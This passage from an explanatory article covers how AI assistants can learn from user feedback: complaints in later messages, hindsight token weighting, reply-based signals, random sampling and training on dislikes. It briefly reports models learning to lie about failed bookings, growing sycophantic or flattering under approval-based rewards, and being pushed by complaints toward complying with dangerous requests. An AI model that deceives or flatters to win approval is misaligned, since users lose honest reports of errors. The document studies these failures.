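Invalid commands and misplaced goodbyes have the same basic cause. The policy could do something users disliked without losing any reward. Meta could have tested this using thumbs-down clicks from its users, since a reward that counted them might have penalized a goodbye in reply to a greeting.

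More complete feedback would not have helped with refusals, because someone who asks for something dangerous and doesn't get it is dissatisfied, and would record a dislike if she reacted at all. In the booking experiment, users gave negative feedback when the assistant honestly reported an error, and this helped teach the model to lie.

GPT-4o is harder to classify. Its thumbs data included dislikes, and every choice between two answers rejects one of them, so missing negative feedback can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI's accounts don't say how likely satisfied and dissatisfied users were to press the buttons, and a shortage of thumbs-down ratings may have made the problem worse. But users who compared HH side by side with other versions preferred it, which suggests that the problem was approval itself.

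Giving the reward model more weight made several of these failures worse, but did not cause them. In Meta's test, the repeated goodbyes appeared only in the aggressive version, but a weight of 0.1 was enough to nearly triple the share of messages containing "bye". Tripling that weight raised the share by less than another 50%. A low weight limited the habit, but the reward model still gave farewells its highest scores.

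## Finding the missing disapproval

Meta's misplaced goodbyes and Cursor's invalid commands persisted because the training data contained too little evidence against them. Developers can look for that evidence in what users write and do next, ask users for it, or make greater use of the few strong dislikes they already have.

### Complaints in later messages

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* sorts written feedback into five categories. One of the researchers read 223 English conversations from the public collection LMSYS-Chat-1M and found 101 cases of feedback.

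| What the user does | Cases |
|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | 37 |
| Asks for clarification | 24 |
| Points out an error and explains it | 18 |
| Points out an error without explaining | 13 |
| Praises the response | 9 |

The researchers count requests for clarification as negative but place them near the middle, because the user suggests that the response was heading in the right direction. Without these requests, there are still 68 negative cases and only 9 positive ones.

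They then had an open language model, Mixtral, search for feedback. It flagged 134 passages in the hand-labeled conversations, and 58 of them matched the researcher's labels. Those 58 made up 57% of the real cases. The other 76, which were also 57% of what it flagged, did not match. On the full collection, Mixtral produced about 174,000 pieces of feedback, with 15 negative ones for every positive one. At the same error rate, about 99,000 of these would be mistakes, although the researchers consider many of the mismatches debatable.

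Liu, Zhang and Choi labeled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Feedback appeared in 73 of 108 second messages and in 109 of 111 messages from the fifth onward. Most of it was negative. Users who get what they want usually stop early, so this doesn't mean that responses get worse as a conversation goes on. When the team asked GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback, it caught 36% of it, and 61% of what it flagged was correct. Newer models would probably do better, but people don't fully agree on what counts as feedback. When judging whether a message contained any, pairs of human annotators reached a kappa of 0.65 in the first study and 0.70 in the second.

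No detector can find a complaint that the user didn't write. WildFeedback, a set of about 20,000 conversations that researchers picked for signs of feedback, still includes about 6,000 with no second message from the user.

### Training on complaints

The simplest way to use a complaint is to treat it as a thumbs-down. The first study fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on about 8,400 responses that had drawn praise, and GPT-4 preferred the result to the original model in 78% of comparisons. Adding the clearest negative examples with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) raised this to 79%. But fine-tuning on the same number of random responses reached 75%, so most of the gain came from showing the base model examples of chat, and the feedback added only a few points.

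A complaint also contains information that a button press lacks, such as "label the y-axis". Liu, Zhang and Choi tested whether this information helps by having GPT-4o-mini write new answers for 20,000 conversations and training small models on those answers. The table shows the results for Vicuna 7B using WildChat, a collection of everyday ChatGPT conversations. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written by people, and WildBench has longer, harder requests from real users.

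| Training data | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Praised and criticized responses, with KTO | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers where users had complained | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the content of the complaints gave the best score on the easy test and the worst on the hard one, WildBench, where the model scored lower than it had before this training. Liu, Zhang and Choi suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow them less closely. For example, a user who complains that an answer is too short wanted more than she asked for, and a model that learns from her complaint may give too much to someone who wanted only what he asked for.

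Complaints worked much better in a narrow task. Chen and colleagues designed a game in which a person describes some of ten abstract shapes and a model has 20 turns to select them. After each round of games, the researchers used a language model to judge from the players' later messages which selections had gone well, then retrained the game-playing model on those judgments. Over six rounds, the share of games won rose from 31% to 82%. The original model, tested again at the end, still won only 33%, so the players hadn't simply become better at describing shapes. But these players could see the right answer, which someone asking an assistant about a medicine usually can't do.

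In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify user messages in WildChat, a collection of open conversations with ChatGPT. It labeled 26.5% as repeat attempts at a request, with feedback, and 1.25% as praise. The team had a small Llama model rewrite each criticized response using the complaint, then trained it to prefer the rewrite. Another language model judged its responses against ChatGPT's originals, and its win rate rose from 32.5% to 52.0%. Training on rewrites made without the complaints raised it to 46.3%, so about 14 points of the 20-point gain didn't depend on what the users had said.

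The rewrites also needed heavy filtering, because some users had given harmful feedback or contradicted their own earlier requests. In a separate comparison, training improved the score by 23.4 points when reward models had first removed poor examples, and by only 2.5 points when they hadn't. The method doesn't replace the usual reward model, because it relies on one for this filtering.

Jin and colleagues also simulated users who told the model which step of a math solution was wrong, without saying how to fix it. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated complaints were based on solutions that human annotators had checked step by step, so they were far more reliable than ordinary complaints.

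### Learning from hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a separate feedback detector. They show the model the user's next message and measure how this changes the probability of each token (a word or part of one) in the response it follows:

$$A_i=\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's probability for the $i$th token given the text before it, and $q_i$ is its probability for that token when it has also seen the next message. Training makes tokens with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely.

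In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or no. The assistant says yes and then explains, and the user objects. If the objection lowers the probability of the first extra word from 60% to 6%, that word's $A_i$ is $\log 0.1 \approx -2.3$, so training discourages it. The probability of "yes" barely changes, so it isn't penalized, whereas a thumbs-down would count against the whole response.

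If the next message is about an unrelated subject, it barely changes the probabilities, so the method learns almost nothing from it. This avoids the false zeros that come from counting silence as dislike. After training on 14,000 conversations that researchers had selected for feedback, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on every main test, including from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness. When trained on 14,000 random conversations instead, it reached 50.7% on AlpacaEval and got slightly worse at hard math and coding questions. A smaller Qwen model gained more on AlpacaEval but got worse at the hard questions even when trained on the selected conversations.

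The method depends on how the model responds to objections. Suppose the assistant explains that muscle can't turn into fat, and the user insists that it can. If the model tends to back down when challenged, it will give its correction a lower probability once it sees the objection, and training will teach it to back down before anyone has objected. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish benign from adversarial feedback. After only 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat its original version in more than 85% of comparisons. A user who likes flattery might be able to teach it to flatter just as quickly.

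### Rewarding replies

Developers can also ignore what a user's reply says and record only whether the user replied, or how long the reply was. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tried this with 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict which messages would produce it, then had the chatbot write 20 candidate replies and send the one with the highest score. Crowdworkers compared the selected replies with the ordinary chatbot's, and a language model checked them for bad behavior.

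| Signal | Lead over ordinary chatbot | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| User replies at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| Reply has 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| Reply is positive and has 5 words or more | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| Reply is joyful and has 5 words or more | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

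The first column is the percentage of comparisons the new replies won minus the percentage they lost. Selecting for any response from people made the chatbot more provocative without making it better, because people also answer messages that annoy them, and angry responses count the same as friendly ones. Selecting for long responses gave the best overall result, but some long responses are angry too. The percentages all fall on whole or half points, which suggests samples of about 200. If so, the increase in unfriendly messages could be chance, but the halving of controversial messages under the "joyful" signal probably isn't.

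Every signal made the chatbot ask for information more often. Meta's reward for hearts had the opposite effect, because hearts tend to come at the end of a conversation, while a reply continues it. Rewarding joy also has a drawback. Pang and colleagues point out that avoiding controversy may mean avoiding serious subjects, such as injustice or a user's bad news.

### Asking a random sample

If a developer picks responses at random and asks users whether those responses helped, the developer knows each user's chance of being asked and doesn't have to estimate who would have volunteered an opinion. For example, if the assistant asks after 10% of medical answers and 1% of all others, each user's reply about a medical answer counts 10 times and each other reply counts 100 times.

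But people can still ignore the question. Suppose the assistant asks 10,000 users whether they are satisfied, and 7,000 are. If 30% of the satisfied users answer and 15% of the dissatisfied ones do, the developer gets 2,100 yeses and 450 noes, and satisfaction appears to be 82% instead of 70%.

Survey researchers deal with this by taking a second random sample from the people who didn't answer and trying much harder to reach them, for instance by paying them. Here 7,450 users didn't answer, and 4,900 of them (66%) were satisfied. If the developer persuades 500 of these users to answer, the combined estimate is

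$$\frac{2{,}100+0.66\times7{,}450}{10{,}000}\approx70\%,$$

with a margin of error of about three percentage points. The second sample is expensive per answer, but a few hundred answers can correct the bias in thousands.

Asking users to choose between two answers removes another source of bias, since someone who rarely presses thumbs-up still has to pick one. The two answers about the museum satisfy 80% and 60% of users. If whether a user likes one is independent of whether she likes the other, 32% of users like only the terse answer and 12% like only the farewell. Among these users, the terse answer wins 73% of the time. Its odds of winning, 2.67 to 1, equal the ratio of the two answers' odds of satisfying a user, so a Bradley–Terry model would learn the correct log-odds gap. The other 56% like both or neither. If they have to choose and do so at random, the terse answer's share of all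 choices falls to 60%, so offering a "no preference" option helps.

Comparisons don't show whether either answer was good, and users can still prefer the more flattering one. Asking for a reason helps a little with the second problem. A developer who knows that a user disliked an answer because the assistant refused can set that dislike aside for review instead of treating it like a report of broken code. *When Top-ranked Recommendations Fail* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers why people reject videos. On a commercial platform, the system reduced quick skips by 9.4% and increased watch time by 6.2%, though longer viewing doesn't prove that viewers were better off.

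### Asking again later

Many dislikes form only after the user has read the response. Some of Claude's users, for example, didn't regret a message it had drafted until they had sent it.

Suppose 1,000 people ask how to stop a tap from dripping. Half get a quick fix that satisfies 85% of them at first, but it fails for most within a week, leaving 35% satisfied. The other half get longer instructions that satisfy 70% at first and 65% a week later. A reward based on first reactions favors the quick fix, and basing it on reactions a week later reverses that preference.

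People who had a bad experience may leave during the delay, so the later sample can be even more lopsided than the first unless the developer also contacts former users. A developer that retrains every few hours, as Cursor does, would be learning from reactions to a model it replaced long ago. Developers can collect some later evidence without a survey, such as whether an edit is still in the code. But if the assistant has persuaded someone of something false and nothing ever contradicts it, they won't notice the error later either.

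### Making disapproval easier

Small design changes can lead people to volunteer more dislikes. Mozilla Foundation's *Meager and inadequate* describes a browser extension that added a one-click "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos, where the site's own controls take at least two clicks. People with the button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for people without it. A few very active users made this difference too noisy to be statistically significant. Among people who gave feedback at most 50 times, the difference was significant, at 50 versus 23 per 1,000 videos. The button did not reduce how much people watched.

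People also need to know that a control exists and believe that it works. For *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick tested YouTube's controls with automated accounts and surveyed 300 American users. According to Liu's summary of the study (2024), 44% of those surveyed hadn't known about the "Not interested" button. Among those who knew about it, 83% had used it on unwanted recommendations.

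The two studies differ on how well the controls work. In the automated accounts, "Not interested" removed 88% of the unwanted recommendations on the homepage but had little effect on those shown beside a playing video. In Mozilla's experiment with real users, even the best control prevented fewer than half of the unwanted recommendations. An automated account may be easier to correct because its viewing history contains little except the unwanted topic.

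If pressing thumbs-down in a chat produced a second attempt, users would have a practical reason to press it. The developer would then have to distinguish users who disliked the first answer from those who were curious to see another.

### Putting rare dislikes to work

*Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders* (Wang, Halpern and colleagues at Google, 2023) found that a recommender on a short-content platform with billions of users learns much more from dislikes when it trains on them directly. When a user dislikes an item that the model recommends with probability $p$, the method adds the loss $-\log(1-p)$. This loss is 0.69 at $p=0.5$ and only 0.01 at $p=0.01$, so the model gains little by lowering $p$ further once the item is unlikely. A negative reward in the usual loss would have let the model gain without limit by pushing $p$ toward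 zero.

In a live test on the homepage, the new loss reduced the rate of dislikes by 2.4% and repeated dislikes of the same creator by 9.6%. Giving the model a user's past dislikes as input, without training against them, reduced the dislike rate by a statistically insignificant 0.3%. Fewer dislikes could also mean that users had stopped using the button, so the engineers ran 2,000 simulations that differed only in whether the user disliked the fiftieth item. With the new loss, a dislike reduced similar recommendations by more than 60%, compared with about 23% when past dislikes were only an input.

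Training a chat model on a dislike changes its answers for everyone, whereas a recommender can respond by changing only what it shows that one user. It therefore matters much more for the chat model whether other users share the dislike.

Rare dislikes can also help interpret other behavior. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, wanted to know how strongly clicks, replies and other actions indicate that a Twitter user values a notification. As an anchor they used the "See less often" button, on the assumption that nobody presses it on a notification they value. Let $V=1$ if the user values the notification, let $A=1$ if she presses the button, and let $b$ stand for everything else she does. Every press comes from a user with $V=0$, so

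$$P(V=0\mid b)=\frac{P(A=1\mid b)}{d(b)},$$

where $d(b)$ is the chance that a user who doesn't value the notification presses the button. This mirrors the earlier correction for approvals, which divided the rate of approval by the reaction propensity.

The data don't contain $d(b)$, so Milli and colleagues made further assumptions. They let $d(b)$ depend only on whether the user had seen the notification in the app and whether she had clicked or opened it. They also compared notifications chosen by an algorithm with others Twitter had sent at random, and assumed that users valued half of the algorithm's choices and none of the random ones.

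Suppose users click on 7% of random notifications and 10% of chosen ones. The share of clicked notifications that users didn't value is then $0.5\times0.07/0.10$, or 35%. If 3.5% of clicks on chosen notifications lead to "See less often", $d$ for users who click is $0.035/0.35$, or 10%.

Users often click before they decide to complain, and ignoring this makes the estimates badly wrong. Suppose $d$ is 10% after a click but 2% otherwise. Its average over all the chosen notifications is about 2.6%. Dividing the 3.5% by this average would imply that users didn't value 137% of the notifications they clicked on. Milli and colleagues' simplest model produced impossible values of this kind for almost every action. A second model included most of the links between actions but left out the effect of clicking and opening. The table compares its estimates with those of the full model.

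| User's action | Chance of value, effect left out | Chance of value, effect included |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the notification | 32% | 65% |
| Watches the video | 25% | 77% |
| Follows a link | 32% | 84% |
| Replies | 57% | 93% |

The starting assumption was 50%, so the second model treated most signs of interest as evidence against value. The full model's order looks sensible, which was the main test of the model. Milli and colleagues recommend comparing such estimates with survey answers but didn't do so. The percentages also depend on their guesses about how many notifications users valued.

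Researchers studying Twitter decided against using likes as a positive anchor because people also like a tweet to bookmark it or to end a conversation, much as Meta AI's users leave a heart to say goodbye. For a coding assistant, a user undoing all of its work might be a good negative anchor. In general conversation, a thumbs-down could serve as an anchor for dissatisfaction but not for poor quality, because some people dislike good answers.

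### Are dislikes better evidence than likes?

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues that developers should mainly learn what people reject. What makes an answer good depends on who is asking and why, and no list of examples can cover every case. Errors are more definite. For example, it is wrong to call Paris the capital of Germany, whoever asks. The paper borrows philosopher Karl Popper's point that one counterexample can refute a general claim, while no number of confirming cases can prove it. Each new prohibition therefore permanently rules out some bad answers, and eventually most of what remains is acceptable. As evidence, the paper cites work in which penalizing wrong solutions to math problems, without rewarding correct ones, matched standard reinforcement learning.

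However, in that experiment and most of the paper's examples, someone can check whether the answer is wrong. A user's dislike often reflects a preference, such as for a shorter answer or a different conclusion, and depends on context as much as a like does. The paper acknowledges that tone, creativity and helpfulness may need positive examples.

Popper's asymmetry also requires reliable counterexamples. Suppose 1% of readers wrongly dislike a correct answer. If a single dislike ruled it out, the chance that it would remain acceptable after 300 readers would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. To avoid this, a developer has to weigh dislikes against likes, which removes the supposed advantage of steadily accumulating prohibitions.

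In experiments with both kinds of label, neither was always better. In Chen and colleagues' game, models that learned only from successes did better than models that also learned from failures. The game has ten shapes, of which three to five are correct, so there are 582 possible selections. Learning that a complete selection is right identifies the answer, while learning that it is wrong rules out only one of the 582. However, the models that used failures were also trained with different algorithms, which may explain some of the difference. In the robot experiments described earlier, bad labels helped more than good ones because most of the recorded attempts were failures.

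The more serious problem is that people dislike some things an assistant ought to do, such as refusing a dangerous request or admitting that a booking failed. In Liu, Zhang and Choi's two collections, however, refusals made up less than 3% of responses and were no more common before complaints than before praise or in random samples. Most complaints in ordinary chat are therefore about something else. But a policy learns how to respond to each kind of request separately, so the few complaints about refusing dangerous ones could still train it to comply with them.

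It is safer to treat a complaint as a reason to check a response than as proof that the response was bad. Suppose 500 of 10,000 answers contain a factual error, and users complain about 200 answers, half of them wrongly. Checking those 200 answers would find 100 errors, while checking 200 answers at random would find about 10. But the other 400 errors drew no complaint, so the developer can find them only by also checking answers that nobody complained about.
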